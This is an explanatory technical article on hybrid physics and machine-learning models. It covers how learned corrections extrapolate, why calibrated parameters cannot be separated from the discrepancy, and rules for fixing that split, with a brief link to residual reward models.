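# Hybrid physics and machine-learning models: how their learned corrections extrapolate, and what this says about residual reward models

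## How a known model and a learned correction are combined

A hybrid model combines equations from first principles with a component learned from data. Engineers also call it a grey-box model, since it sits between a white box, in which every equation has a physical meaning, and a black box such as a neural network, a flexible function whose many adjustable numbers (weights) have no physical meaning. The idea dates from chemical engineering in the early 1990s, and its terminology never settled. Thummerer (2026), in *Scientific machine learning for hybrid modeling in real world engineering*, lists semi-physical, semi-mechanistic and neuro-mechanistic modelling among the names for much the same thing.

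People combine a physical model with a learned one because the two tend to fail in opposite ways. In Thummerer's comparison, a physical model extrapolates well as long as its assumptions hold, but its simplifications limit its accuracy. A learned model can match almost any function within its training range (the inputs its training data cover), but it generally extrapolates badly, meaning that it predicts poorly outside that range. A hybrid model is meant to be as accurate as the learned model and to extrapolate as well as the physical one. Combining them does not guarantee good extrapolation, which depends on how the learned part behaves outside its training range.

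### The additive form

The simplest arrangement adds the parts together:

y = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

For example, an engineer may want to predict how hard a car following another will accelerate over the next tenth of a second. The measured acceleration is y, and the inputs x are the speeds and accelerations of both cars and the gap between them. The prior model f is the known formula that receives the correction. Here it could be the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard traffic-engineering formula in which a car accelerates less as it nears its desired speed and as the gap shrinks relative to a desired gap. The formula's adjustable numbers are denoted θ, and fitting them to observations is called calibration. In *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning*, Liang, Long and colleagues (2025) calibrated this formula on recordings from a Swedish test track and obtained, among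 other values, a desired speed of about 23 metres per second and a minimum gap of about 1.6 metres.

The discrepancy δ is the true gap between reality and the prior model. For example, the driver formula has no term for the leading car's acceleration, so a following car that reacts to it will deviate from f in a regular way. Noise is whatever does not repeat, such as sensor jitter. Engineers cannot observe δ directly, so they use a learned estimate of it, called a residual, which usually comes from a network trained on the differences between the measurements and f. Changing θ also changes δ, which is one reason why it is often impossible to determine the two separately from data.

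Much of the literature uses "first principles" loosely, applying the term even to a formula for driving habits. This matters for extrapolation because a prior model deserves trust outside the data only if something other than those data supports it.

Rudolph, Kurz and Rakitsch (2024), in *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns*, call the additive form the delta model and trace its use in chemical processes, groundwater and turbulent flow.

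### Other ways of joining the parts

*From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) covers many hybrid designs with one expression, y = Comp(M(x), N(x, M(x))), where M is the mechanistic model, N is the learned part, and Comp is the rule that combines them. When Comp is addition, this is the delta model.

In the serial form a network supplies an unknown quantity inside an equation that engineers otherwise trust. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network‐first principles approach to process modeling*, built one for a fed-batch bioreactor, a tank of growing cells that receives nutrient during the run. The balance for the cells reads roughly

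dX/dt = μ·X − (F/V)·X

where X is the concentration of cells, F the feed flow and V the volume. The growth rate μ is hard to derive and hard to measure, so a network estimates it from conditions such as nutrient concentration and temperature. The accounting of mass then holds whatever number the network returns, though a wrong μ still gives a wrong harvest. Psichogios and Ungar reported better interpolation and extrapolation than a plain network gave. The review *Integrating Mechanistic and Data-Driven Models for Neurological Disorders through Differentiable Programming* (2026) credits their work, along with that of Su and colleagues, with starting the field.

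A multiplicative correction has the form y = f(x, θ)·c(x). It suits errors that grow with the prediction, as when a dirty heat exchanger transfers only a fraction of the heat the textbook formula predicts. No correction means c = 1, rather than 0 as in the additive form. For positive quantities, taking logarithms makes the correction additive. Where f is zero, the corrected prediction is also zero whatever the value of c, so this form can't fix errors there.

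Engineers can also add the network to the right-hand side of a differential equation:

dx/dt = f(x, u, θ) + δ(x, u)

Here x is the state of the system and u its outside inputs. The correction adjusts the state's rate of change, and a numerical solver adds up the corrected rates to produce a prediction. An early error therefore stays in the state and affects all later predictions.

Finally, a network can take the physics model's output as its input. Rudolph and colleagues write this as H(x) = D(P(x)), where P is the physics model and D is the learned part. *Estimation and Optimization of Ship Fuel Consumption in Maritime* (2026) reports that this is the most common grey-box design for ship fuel use, and that its performance depends on the quality of the physics model. Because the network produces the final output, there is no separate correction that could shrink to zero and leave only the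 physics model's prediction. Ship engineers call this design serial too, so the order of the parts is not clear from that word alone.

Serial and parallel structures can also be combined. According to the literature survey in *DNA* (2026), Chen and Ierapetritou compared serial, parallel (additive) and combined structures on a stirred-tank reactor and two pharmaceutical cases. The combined structure handled disturbances best and extrapolated better.

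### Freezing the prior model, or fitting everything at once

There are two ways to train the additive form. The first is to calibrate θ, freeze it, and fit the network to the error that remains at each data point. The network then cannot change the parameters, and anyone can inspect the correction separately. The drawback is that θ was calibrated without the network, so the parameter values may already be distorted to compensate for physics missing from the formula.

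Joint training instead searches over θ and the network's weights together to minimize the total error. *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (2026) applies this to vehicle dynamics. It combines tyre and drivetrain formulas that have 16 unknown parameters with a network that corrects the forces, and stacks all the unknowns in one vector. In principle, joint training can fit the training data at least as well as the frozen method because it has more freedom. But where the formula and the network could both explain a pattern, minimizing the total error does not favour the formula.

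Carli, Clement and colleagues (2026) use the frozen method in *Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics*. They wanted compact equations for a large simulation of how hauliers take up electric trucks, with twelve state variables and a horizon of 40 years. They first fitted a sparse polynomial (one with most of its coefficients forced to zero) to the simulator's output. Then they froze the coefficients and added a small network to the right-hand side of the differential equation. They set the weights and biases of the network's output layer to zero, so the hybrid model was identical to the polynomial when training began.

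That guarantees only the starting point, and training can then move the network anywhere. Carli and colleagues therefore tracked the size of the network's contribution relative to the polynomial's. The ratio began at 0.0036 and settled at about 0.14, which they interpret as a minor correction to a dominant model. In a last phase they unfroze the polynomial and tuned both parts together, so the finished model results from both methods. The polynomial, which they label fixed physics, is also a curve fitted to simulator output, so it has no more independent support outside the data than the network has.

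### Why a correction should be easier to learn

If the prior model already captures the main trend, the remaining correction should be smaller and smoother than the whole function, so a network should need fewer examples to learn it. Rudolph and colleagues call this a main advantage of the delta model, particularly where data are sparse.

Liang and colleagues try to turn the intuition into theorems. They measure difficulty by the Lipschitz constant, which for a smooth curve is its steepest slope, and write L_g for the constant of the full function and L_r for that of the discrepancy. To prove the theorems, they assume that L_r is smaller than L_g, and that the upper bound on the network's squared error is smaller when it learns the discrepancy (c_r) than when it learns the full function (c_g). They motivate both assumptions by remarking that the prior model captures the dominant behaviour,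 but do not prove either.

The discrepancy between a prior model and the truth can be larger and steeper than the truth itself. Suppose the truth is a sine wave and the prior model has the right shape and amplitude but lags by a phase φ. Subtracting one from the other leaves another sine wave, with 2·sin(φ/2) times the original amplitude. Once the lag passes a sixth of a cycle, this discrepancy is larger and steeper than the truth. *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin* (2022) warns more generally that learning a correction may not work well if the first-principles model misses the relevant physics.

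Granted the assumptions, Liang and colleagues argue for savings in network size, training time and data:

- To approximate any function of steepness L on an interval from a to b by straight pieces, with total error at most ε, they derive a requirement of L(b − a)²/(4ε) pieces, rounded up. More pieces mean more parameters in a simple network, so a smaller L should allow a smaller network.
- Gradient descent is the step-by-step downhill search that trains networks. For convex (bowl-shaped) functions, its average error after T steps of size η is at most B²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2, where B limits the distance from the minimum. A smaller L tightens the bound.
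- The number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with c², so halving the error bound cuts the requirement to a quarter.

These results are weaker than the paper's summary of them. They compare upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound for a whole class of functions does not make every function in the class easier to approximate. A straight line of slope 10 has a large Lipschitz constant but needs only one piece. If a poor prior model turns that line into a ripple with a maximum slope of 1, the constant falls but the number of pieces rises. The proof also gives a straight line as the case that needs the full number of pieces, which cannot be right. The result on training time has a different problem. The L in that bound is the steepness of the function being minimized, which in training is the error as a function of the weights, but the paper's assumption is about steepness with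 respect to inputs such as speed and gap.

The size bound is loose, as the worked example shows. The truth is cos x − sin x and the prior model is cos x, so only −sin x is left to learn. This lowers the steepest slope of the learned function from √2 to 1, which by the formula should reduce the number of pieces by about 29 per cent. Liang and colleagues counted a reduction of about 15 per cent.

Their measurements on the car data are more persuasive. They trained the same type of sequence network either to predict acceleration directly or to correct the driver formula. The corrected formula had the lower error with 20 to 200 training samples, though its lead was clearest below 100 and small beyond 150.

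None of these results applies outside the training range. The sampling results assume that training examples and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, which excludes any change of conditions. If the smoothness assumption held everywhere, it would limit how fast the true discrepancy could change away from the data, but not how fast the network's output could change. Nobody can check the slope of δ where there are no measurements.

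The expectation that the physical model will predict well where training data is missing has a separate origin. Rudolph and colleagues state it explicitly and illustrate it with a simulated accelerometer whose training record has a gap. Inside the gap, their learned correction returned to zero because of the statistical method they chose, so the hybrid model followed the physical equation. That equation was bound to do well there because they had generated the signal from it, adding only small local effects.

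### Three ways out of the training range

The simplest way a learned correction ends up outside its training data is that conditions change for reasons unrelated to the model's errors. For example, an engineer trains the correction on dry tarmac and then applies it on ice, or trains it on data from one factory and applies it to another.

The car-following experiment is an offline test, so each prediction starts from recorded data and an error in one does not affect the next. A coupled run adds feedback, because the predicted acceleration changes the speed and gap from which the next prediction starts. A steady, uncorrected error of 0.05 metres per second squared would shift the gap by 90 metres within a minute. By then the correction may be working on gaps that no car in the data had. Liang and colleagues leave feedback to future work. Carli and colleagues did run their freight model forward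 from unseen starting conditions, which tests feedback and new conditions together. Nine of the twelve states still tracked the simulator closely. The error in one state rose from about 4 per cent on the training scenarios to 30 per cent, which Carli and colleagues attribute to a hard capacity switch in the simulator that is difficult to reproduce with smooth functions.

The last way a model can be taken outside its training data is through search by an optimiser. Suppose an engineer uses the bioreactor model to find the feeding schedule with the highest predicted yield. Among thousands of candidate schedules, some have a high predicted yield only because the correction is wrong there. The search favours those schedules, whereas new weather would expose the model's errors only by chance. Process engineers have built in checks for this problem. *Hybrid modeling bioreactor systems using first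 principles and deep neural networks constraints* describes feed-rate optimisation with tests for undue extrapolation, one of which checks whether a candidate lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point.

Reward learning can also use an additive form, r = proxy + correction. The proxy takes the place of the physics and is an imperfect but easy-to-obtain measure of what people want. The correction is learned from judgements about which behaviour is better. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) applies this method to robotics. Because a reward is meant to be maximised, these models are ordinarily used with an optimiser that searches for high-reward behaviour.

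## Why data cannot separate the model's parameters from the correction

An additive hybrid model has two unknown parts, the parameters θ of the prior model and the discrepancy δ, but instruments only ever measure their sum. Write r(x) for what the real system does at input x once the noise has averaged out. Then:

1. The model requires r(x) = f(x, θ) + δ(x).
2. Pick any value of θ and set δ(x) = r(x) − f(x, θ).
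3. The sum now equals r(x) at every x, so no measurement of r can count against the θ picked.

The non-identifiability argument, much as O'Hagan (2014) sets it out in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, is that an engineer with unlimited observations would learn r exactly within the training range, but θ could still in principle be anything. Tuo and Wu (2015) argue in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* that even someone who knew both reality and the computer model as complete functions could not work out a unique pair (θ, δ). Better instruments and longer experiments would therefore not help separate θ from δ.

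The argument assumes that δ can take any shape. If the engineer allows only a constant offset, for example, most values of θ will fit badly and the data can rule them out. But people usually add a learned correction because they don't know the shape of the error, so they choose a very flexible function. The same three-line argument also works for a multiplicative correction, with c(x) = r(x)/f(x, θ) wherever f is not zero.

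A falling ball shows how the trade-off arises. The textbook formula has one parameter, the gravitational acceleration g, and leaves out air resistance. A lower g makes the ball land later, and so does air resistance, so a flexible correction can compensate for a wrong g. *The ball-drop model*, an online teaching example, simulates a drop from a 60-metre tower with measurements of height, velocity and acceleration. A standard flexible correction predicts well at times where there are data, but estimating g robustly requires a correction that includes more knowledge of the missing physics.

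Testing the model on held-out data from the same range cannot reveal a wrong split either, because every split makes the same predictions there.

### Confounding and missing data are separate problems

Statisticians call the trade-off between θ and δ confounding. It disappears once the engineer freezes the prior model by fixing θ at some value θ̂. The correction then has a single target, the discrepancy r(x) − f(x, θ̂), which enough data will determine throughout the training range, even if θ̂ is physically wrong.

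The other problem is that nobody has measured r outside the training range, so nobody has measured δ there. Two corrections can agree at every training point and differ by any amount just outside that range. Freezing the prior model does not solve this problem. Similarly, designers of a residual reward model can fix the proxy reward in advance, which avoids confounding between the proxy parameters and the correction, but they still have no data to constrain the correction in situations that people never judged.

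Both problems affect the fallback, which is what the hybrid model predicts where the residual has faded to zero. The fallback is f(x, θ), so it depends on which θ the fitting procedure selected. Values of θ that lead to the same predictions inside the training range can lead to very different ones outside it.

Woody, Ghaffari and Hund (2019), in *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors*, therefore distinguish two uses of calibration. For interpolative prediction, within the region where data exist, only the sum of the model and its correction has to be right. The model and the correction matter separately for extrapolative prediction, which includes using a fitted parameter in another model or combining calibrated models of subsystems to predict the whole system.

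### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) studied the problem on an example small enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort x into work y, and the prior model is a straight line, y = βx, where β is the rate at which the machine converts effort into work. In reality friction and similar losses take a growing share as the effort increases:

r(x) = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)

The true β is 0.65, the slope of this curve at the origin, where losses are negligible. At x = 4, a line with this slope predicts 2.6 units of work, but the machine delivers about 2.17.

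Suppose first that the engineer ignores the discrepancy and fits the line by least squares. The table gives the estimates of β that O'Hagan reports, with standard deviations in brackets, for measurements spaced evenly over three ranges of effort.

| Number of measurements | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
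| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

A short calculation accounts for the last row. With unlimited data, least squares through the origin gives

β̂ = ∫ x·r(x) dx / ∫ x² dx

which is an average of the ratio r(x)/x, weighted by x². That ratio is 0.65/(1 + 0.05x). It lies below 0.65 for every positive x and falls as x grows, so every range gives too low an estimate, and ranges with higher effort give lower ones. The best-fitting β therefore depends on where the engineer took the measurements as well as on the machine. An engineer who calibrates at low effort and another who calibrates at high effort will disagree about a constant of the same machine, and collecting more data of the same kind will not reconcile them.

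### Why more data make the wrong answer more confident

The standard deviations in the table shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of measurements, but the gap between the estimate and the true value of 0.65 doesn't. Over the range from 2 to 6, the estimate is about 5 standard deviations below the true value with 11 measurements and about 17 below with 91. The one estimate close to the true value, 0.656 from 31 measurements at low effort, is close by luck, since more data on that range lower it to 0.605.

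The standard deviation from ordinary regression is calculated as if every departure from the line were independent noise, which averages out over many measurements. The discrepancy does not, because it is the same each time the engineer returns to the same x. The formula has no term for this discrepancy, so it gives a small standard deviation whenever n is large.

The engineer may not notice the curvature. Over the range from 0.1 to 4, the best line stays within about 0.1 of the true curve, and O'Hagan remarks that even in this trivial example it takes a lot of data to see any curve at all.

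His other example shows the effect on a prediction. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The prior model for its temperature at time t is θ₁·t·exp(−θ₂·t), while the truth is 10t/(1 + t²/10)^1.5, which peaks at 12.17 when t is 2.24. Each fit used 91 observations and no discrepancy term. When the observations stopped at t = 1, before the peak, the estimated peak temperature was 19.42 with a standard deviation of 1.55, so it was about 4.7 standard deviations too high. When they stopped at t = 2, the estimate was closer, at 14.75, but its standard deviation was only 0.38, so it was about 6.8 standard deviations too high. When they continued to t = 4, past the peak, the estimate was 11.85.

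The estimate of the initial heating rate θ₁ moved the other way, rising from 10.57 to 11.11 to 12.77 as the observations extended to later times. The true value is 10. Because the formula had the wrong shape, fitting the whole curve moved θ₁ further from the heating rate it was supposed to represent. *Introduction to discrepancy models*, from the same teaching material as the ball drop, warns that ignoring a model's limits can reduce its parameters to "fitting variables".

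The frozen method has the same weakness as the straight-line fit because its calibration step also ignores the discrepancy. The desired speed that Liang and colleagues obtained for their driver formula may therefore partly reflect what the formula omits, though the network can still correct the predictions within the range of the training data.

### The Kennedy–O'Hagan model

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed the standard statistical treatment in 2001. They wrote the discrepancy into the model as an unknown function, to be estimated together with θ:

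y = ρ·f(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

The constant ρ rescales the prior model. Later papers often set it to 1 or include it in θ. The method is Bayesian, so the analyst first gives each unknown a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before the measurements. The analyst then uses the data to update each prior to a posterior distribution.

The unknown δ is a whole function, and its prior distribution is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The analyst specifies a mean function, usually zero, and a covariance function, which sets how closely the values at two inputs x and x′ vary together. A common covariance function is τ²·exp(−φ(x − x′)²), where τ sets how large the discrepancy tends to be and φ sets how quickly it varies. With this function, values at neighbouring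 inputs are nearly equal, and values at distant inputs are almost independent.

For a given θ and measurements without noise, the prediction at a new input is

f(x_new, θ) + kᵀK⁻¹(y − f(X, θ))

where X and y are the training inputs and outputs, K holds the covariances among the training inputs, and k holds those between the new input and each training input. The second term is the learned correction, a weighted sum of the gaps between measurement and formula. Far from the data the entries of k approach zero, and the prediction falls back to f(x_new, θ). (Other kinds of learned function behave differently there.)

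When the prior model is a slow simulation, analysts often replace it with a fast statistical approximation, which they estimate together with θ and δ. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* describes this approach as perhaps too flexible, because a poor approximation, a θ that is far off and a compensating δ can together fit the measurements. It cites Liu, Bayarri and Berger, who found cases in which the field measurements had pulled the approximation away from the simulation. They recommended fitting the approximation to simulation runs only.

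On the simple machine, O'Hagan reports that adding the Gaussian process makes the posterior distribution for β much broader. It no longer narrows around a wrong value as data accumulate, but it doesn't narrow around the true value of 0.65 either, and still misses it. Prediction at x = 1.5, inside the training range of 0 to 4, is good and improves with more data. At x = 6, more data don't help because they all lie below 4. The prediction there is still acceptable, with a wide interval, but predictions get worse at larger x, and O'Hagan cautions that even wide intervals may not be wide enough.

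Two ways of splitting the same curve show what happens beyond the data:

- With β = 0.65, the discrepancy is −0.0325x²/(1 + 0.05x), which is always negative.
- With β = 0.5, the discrepancy is r(x) − 0.5x, which is positive throughout the training range.

Both combinations of β and correction match the machine's output exactly for x between 0 and 4. If the correction then fades to zero, only the physics model's prediction remains. At x = 6, that prediction is 3.9 with the true β and 3.0 with the wrong one, and the machine's actual output is 3.0. At x = 10, the predictions are 6.5 and 5.0, and the actual output is about 4.3.

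The physically correct parameter therefore gives the worse extrapolation here. With β = 0.65, the model is accurate only when combined with the discrepancy, which has reached −0.9 by x = 6 and which the fallback leaves out. A lower β absorbs some of the friction, so the model still accounts for part of it where the correction is no longer applied.

This complicates a common reason for wanting the physical value, which O'Hagan suggests should extrapolate better than a merely tuned one. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, credit their method's extrapolation to its more accurate recovery of physical parameters. They also warn that the best-fitting parameter need not be the physical one, and that predictions that rely on it outside the data may be unreliable. The simple machine supports this warning, but it also shows that predictions can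 be poor outside the data even when the parameter is correct. The correct parameter helps outside the training range if the discrepancy is small there, or if the engineer knows something about the discrepancy's shape.

### What the parameter estimates converge to

If the data don't determine θ, something else must determine the number that the software prints. Tuo and Wu worked out what this is for a simplified version of the Kennedy–O'Hagan model, with a fast computer model, no measurement noise, a known covariance function and maximum likelihood in place of a full Bayesian analysis. Let ε(θ) be the list of gaps between measurement and formula at the training inputs. The estimate is the θ that minimises

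ε(θ)ᵀ K⁻¹ ε(θ)

where K here leaves out the scale τ². Ordinary least squares would minimise ε(θ)ᵀε(θ), the plain sum of squared gaps. The matrix K⁻¹ in the middle makes wavy patterns of error count for far more than smooth ones of the same size. As the training inputs fill the region, the estimate converges to the θ whose discrepancy is smallest by this wave-averse measure, and that is generally not the θ with the smallest average error.

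Tuo and Wu's numerical example has three candidate computer models on the interval from −1 to 1. One model's error is a smooth hump with a root-mean-square size of about 3.2, another's is a smooth error of the same size, and the third's is the wave sin 2πx, with a size of about 0.7. The wave is smaller than the hump at every point of the interval, but the method picks the model with the hump because its score at 11 evenly spaced points is lower, 12.6 against 17,979 for the wave. The method made the same choice when Tuo and Wu estimated the covariance parameter φ from the data, within the range 1 to 6. It ranked the models correctly when they fixed φ above about 4.

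They call the choice wrong, and it is wrong if the goal is to find the computer model closest to reality. It makes more sense for a hybrid model, because the procedure selects the prior model whose error is easiest for the Gaussian process to learn. A smooth hump takes fewer examples to learn than a wave, and once the correction is added, a large smooth error does no harm within the range of the training data.

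Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, showed that the method's predictions converge to the truth as measurements fill the experimental region, however unreasonable the parameter estimates are. For each θ, the correction interpolates the gap r(x) − f(x, θ), and the interpolation error goes to zero as the points get denser. Tuo and Wu bound the error of the prediction, averaged over the posterior distribution of θ, by the error for the worst permitted θ. That error also goes to zero, so the predictions converge whichever θ the posterior favours. The proof assumes a standard family of covariance functions and parameters within bounded sets, and it covers only new inputs inside the experimental region.

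Outside that region, the preference for smooth errors is a disadvantage. Where the correction fades, predictions come from the selected prior model alone, and the procedure selected that model with little regard to the size of its error. If the hump and the wave kept the same sizes further out, the selected model would be off by about 3, even though a model off by less than 1 was available.

Tuo and Wu's limit also helps to explain why O'Hagan's posterior distribution for β stopped narrowing. Under the conditions of their theorem, the score of each θ approaches a finite limit as data accumulate. If the analyst also holds the scale τ of the Gaussian process fixed, even unlimited data can change the relative probability of two values of θ only by a finite factor. The prior distribution for θ therefore keeps its influence however much data are collected, whereas in an ordinary regression that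 influence would fade.

### Where the missing information can come from

Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan recovered the true β only after putting realistic knowledge about the discrepancy into its prior distribution. For the simple machine this knowledge took the form of four constraints on the Gaussian process:

- δ(0) = 0, because no effort produces no work;
- δ′(0) = 0, because losses are negligible at very low effort;
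- δ′(0.5) < 0 and δ′(1.5) < 0, because losses grow with effort.

The constraint δ′(0) = 0 identifies β. Differentiating r(x) = βx + δ(x) at zero gives r′(0) = β + δ′(0), so under the constraint β equals the slope of the real curve at the origin, which dense measurements near zero can determine. Without the constraint, any β fits if δ′(0) makes up the difference. The two inequalities help when data are limited, by ruling out corrections that bend upwards at those points.

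None of the four constraints applies beyond x = 1.5. To predict at x = 6, the engineer also has to know how losses behave at efforts nobody has tried. O'Hagan lists this as a requirement beyond those for calibration and calls it "seriously challenging". The knowledge has to come from an understanding of friction, because the measurements stop at x = 4.

Such knowledge is often hard to state precisely. *Introduction to discrepancy models* observes that physicists can seldom specify exact values and slopes for the discrepancy, and find it easier to say that a theory is more reliable in one regime than in another. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, object that Bayesian remedies of this kind depend on prior information and lack theoretical guarantees. Other statisticians use a rule to separate θ from the correction, for instance by defining θ as the value that minimizes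 the average squared error, or by forbidding the correction from imitating a change in θ. Such a rule gives a unique value of θ, but it need not be the physical one.

In some models it isn't even clear what a parameter's physical value would be. O'Hagan's heated object does not cool exponentially, so the cooling parameter θ₂ doesn't correspond exactly to anything real, and he had to define its true value by convention, as a slope at the curve's point of inflection. Woody and colleagues consider it debatable whether true parameter values exist, and accept them only to the extent that they inform extrapolation. An engineer can at least defend δ′(0) = 0 for the simple machine on physical grounds. The driver formula has no similar justification, because nobody knows of a speed and a gap at which real drivers follow it exactly.

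## Rules that fix the split between model and correction

Observations inside the training range cannot settle θ, so anyone who wants a single split has to add a rule that selects one.

### The smallest correction

One natural rule chooses the θ that leaves the least for the correction to do. Yin and colleagues used it in APHYNITY, a method they published in 2021 for systems that change over time. Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, describe APHYNITY as fitting the data with a hybrid model while minimising the squared size of the residual. In symbols:

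minimise ‖δ‖² over θ and δ, subject to dx/dt = f(x, θ) + δ(x)

L2 calibration, which Tuo and Wu proposed in 2015, does the same for a model that predicts an output directly. It defines θ as the value that minimises

∫ (r(x) − f(x, θ))² dx

over the region of the experiment. The expression in brackets is the discrepancy, so this too is a search for the smallest correction. Unlike the Kennedy–O'Hagan method, it counts smooth and wavy errors equally.

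The answer is unique if exactly one of the functions that the prior model can produce is nearest to reality. A set that has exactly one nearest member for every target is called a Chebyshev set. The straight lines βx form such a set. If the set is curved, several values of θ can tie, just as all points on a circle are equally far from its centre.

For the simple machine, this rule gives the same estimates as least squares with unlimited data, all below the true β. L2 calibration avoids the non-identifiability argument by redefining the true θ as the best-fitting one. In *Physical Parameter Calibration*, Li and Xiong accept this definition for tuning parameters, which have no physical meaning and exist only to make a model fit, but reject it for physical parameters. The integral also covers only the experimental region, so the rule gives no reason to expect good extrapolation.

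### Corrections that cannot imitate the prior model

At the minimum of that integral, a tiny change in θ makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero gives

∫ δ(x) · ∂f(x, θ)/∂θ dx = 0

The derivative ∂f/∂θ is the pattern of shifts in the predictions when θ changes slightly. For the simple machine, this pattern is x, because raising β tilts the line. The equation makes δ orthogonal to this pattern, so δ has no component along it. In 2017 Plumlee built this condition into the Gaussian process prior so that the correction could not mimic a change in θ. His method keeps Kennedy and O'Hagan's Bayesian treatment but targets the same best-fitting θ as L2 calibration.

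Kuang and Lin put the restriction into the structure of the residual model instead. They want a hybrid model to fail visibly when its physics is wrong, so they look for residuals that cannot copy the prior model at any parameter setting. For a given test input, let H(θ) be the prior model's output over time and R(γ) the residual's, where γ stands for the residual's own parameters. They require two long-run averages to be zero for every θ and γ:

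- The average of R(γ)·H(θ). If the prior model is correct, the best-fitting hybrid model then has a residual of zero.
- The average of R(γ)·∂H(θ)/∂θ. The hybrid model then has the same best-fitting θ as the prior model alone, so an engineer can calibrate first, freeze θ and never return to it.

Their example is a pendulum driven by a torque. The prior model is the linearised equation, which is accurate for small swings and responds to a pure wave at the same frequency. They built the residual from polynomials that turn cos t into cos 3t, cos 5t and so on, so it responds only at higher frequencies. The product of two waves with different frequencies averages to zero over time, so both conditions hold for pure-wave inputs of a chosen amplitude.

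With an input amplitude of 4, the residual cut the error on new inputs from 12.45 to 6.25 per cent of the output. Refitting the damping ratio after subtracting the residual changed it by only 0.0003, or 0.047 per cent, which implies an estimate of about 0.64. The rule therefore kept the best-fitting value stable, but that value was more than a quarter higher than the simulated pendulum's actual ratio of 0.5.

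At an amplitude of 10 the pendulum swings over the top, which the linear equation cannot describe. The hybrid model's error on new inputs was then 82 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the physics alone. Kuang and Lin consider this failure a good thing, because a flexible network could have matched the data and hidden the broken physics. Neither result tests extrapolation, since the validation inputs had the same amplitude as the training inputs. The validation inputs were also irregular signals rather than the pure waves for which the two conditions provably hold.

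### Learning from many systems at once

The methods above fit one system at a time. Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, study collections of systems, such as many pendulums that differ in natural frequency, damping and driving force. A generative model describes how data arise from hidden quantities. Theirs describes each recording x as

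x = F(f_P, f_N; z_P, z_N) + noise

Here z_P holds the parameters of the known physics f_P, and z_N holds the numbers that the network f_N uses to represent everything else. For the pendulum, z_P is the natural frequency, and the network has to account for damping and the driving force. A second network, the encoder, infers z_P and z_N from a recording.

The network's half of such a model has its own identifiability problem. Suppose z_N is a pair of independent standard normal numbers. Rotating the pair about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin changes the values but not their joint distribution. A flexible network can undo the rotation, so the original and rotated versions of the model generate the same recordings with the same probabilities but assign different hidden numbers to each pendulum.

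Khemakhem and colleagues showed in 2020 that purely neural generative models are not identifiable if their prior distribution is the same for every recording (unconditional). Ye and colleagues extend this to the neural half of hybrid models with a conceptual argument, not a new proof. The argument does not cover z_P, because a fixed formula cannot compensate for a distortion of its parameters. In practice, the network may still absorb effects that belong to the physics, leaving z_P badly estimated.

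Their remedy is meta-learning, which trains a model on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. The model receives a few context recordings from the same pendulum, and the prior distribution of z_N depends on them. Ye and colleagues prove that this version is identifiable up to a linear transformation of the statistics that describe z_N. The proof assumes, among other things, that different values of the hidden quantities never produce the same output. It also requires at least d·e + 1 sufficiently different systems, where d is the number of hidden quantities and e is the number of statistics describing each one's distribution. For the pendulum, d is 3 and e is 2, so the minimum is 7. In their experiment, the correlation between recovered and true quantities passed 0.85 with seven systems and levelled off from eight systems onward.

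They compared the method with two others that restrain the network, a hybrid variational autoencoder (a standard kind of generative model with an encoder) and APHYNITY. They added an encoder to APHYNITY because the original was meant for data from a single parameter setting. The table gives their results for the simulated pendulum, with all errors as mean squares.

| | APHYNITY, modified | Hybrid autoencoder | Meta-learning version |
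|---|---|---|---|
| Error in natural frequency | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Correlation of z_N with the true quantities | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Error in reconstructing a recording | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Error in predicting from a new starting angle | 2.37 | 1.74 | 0.069 |

The hybrid autoencoder reconstructed recordings slightly better than the meta-learning version, but its prediction error was about 25 times as large. Its error in the natural frequency was less than three times as large. This suggests that most of the meta-learning version's gain in prediction came from learning the correction properly rather than from a better physical parameter.

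The new starting angles came from the same range as in training. For a test outside that range, Ye and colleagues raised the natural frequency to as much as 3.5 after training up to 3.14, and the damping to as much as 1.0 after training up to 0.8. The meta-learning version did best there, and its forecasts also deteriorated more slowly beyond the time span used in training. These are fairly short steps outside the data. (Expert augmentation, which retrains the network on examples that the physical model generates outside the range, addresses such shifts more directly.)

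The experiments also included 21 videos of a real double pendulum. On these, the older methods' prediction error was two to three orders of magnitude larger than their reconstruction error, while the meta-learning version predicted about as well as it reconstructed. There were no labels showing which clips shared the same settings, so the seven preceding clips served as context. The method requires some way to pair recordings from the same system.

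### Fixing the average error in advance

Li and Xiong proposed a rule in 2022 that aims at the physical parameter instead of the best-fitting one. They treat the discrepancy as a function of the trial value θ as well as of x, and write

δ(x, θ) = α(x) + b(x)·(θ − θₚ)

where θₚ is the physical value. The intrinsic discrepancy α is the gap that remains even with the correct parameter. The second term, the parametric discrepancy, is the additional gap due to a wrong θ, and b sets how large it is at each x.

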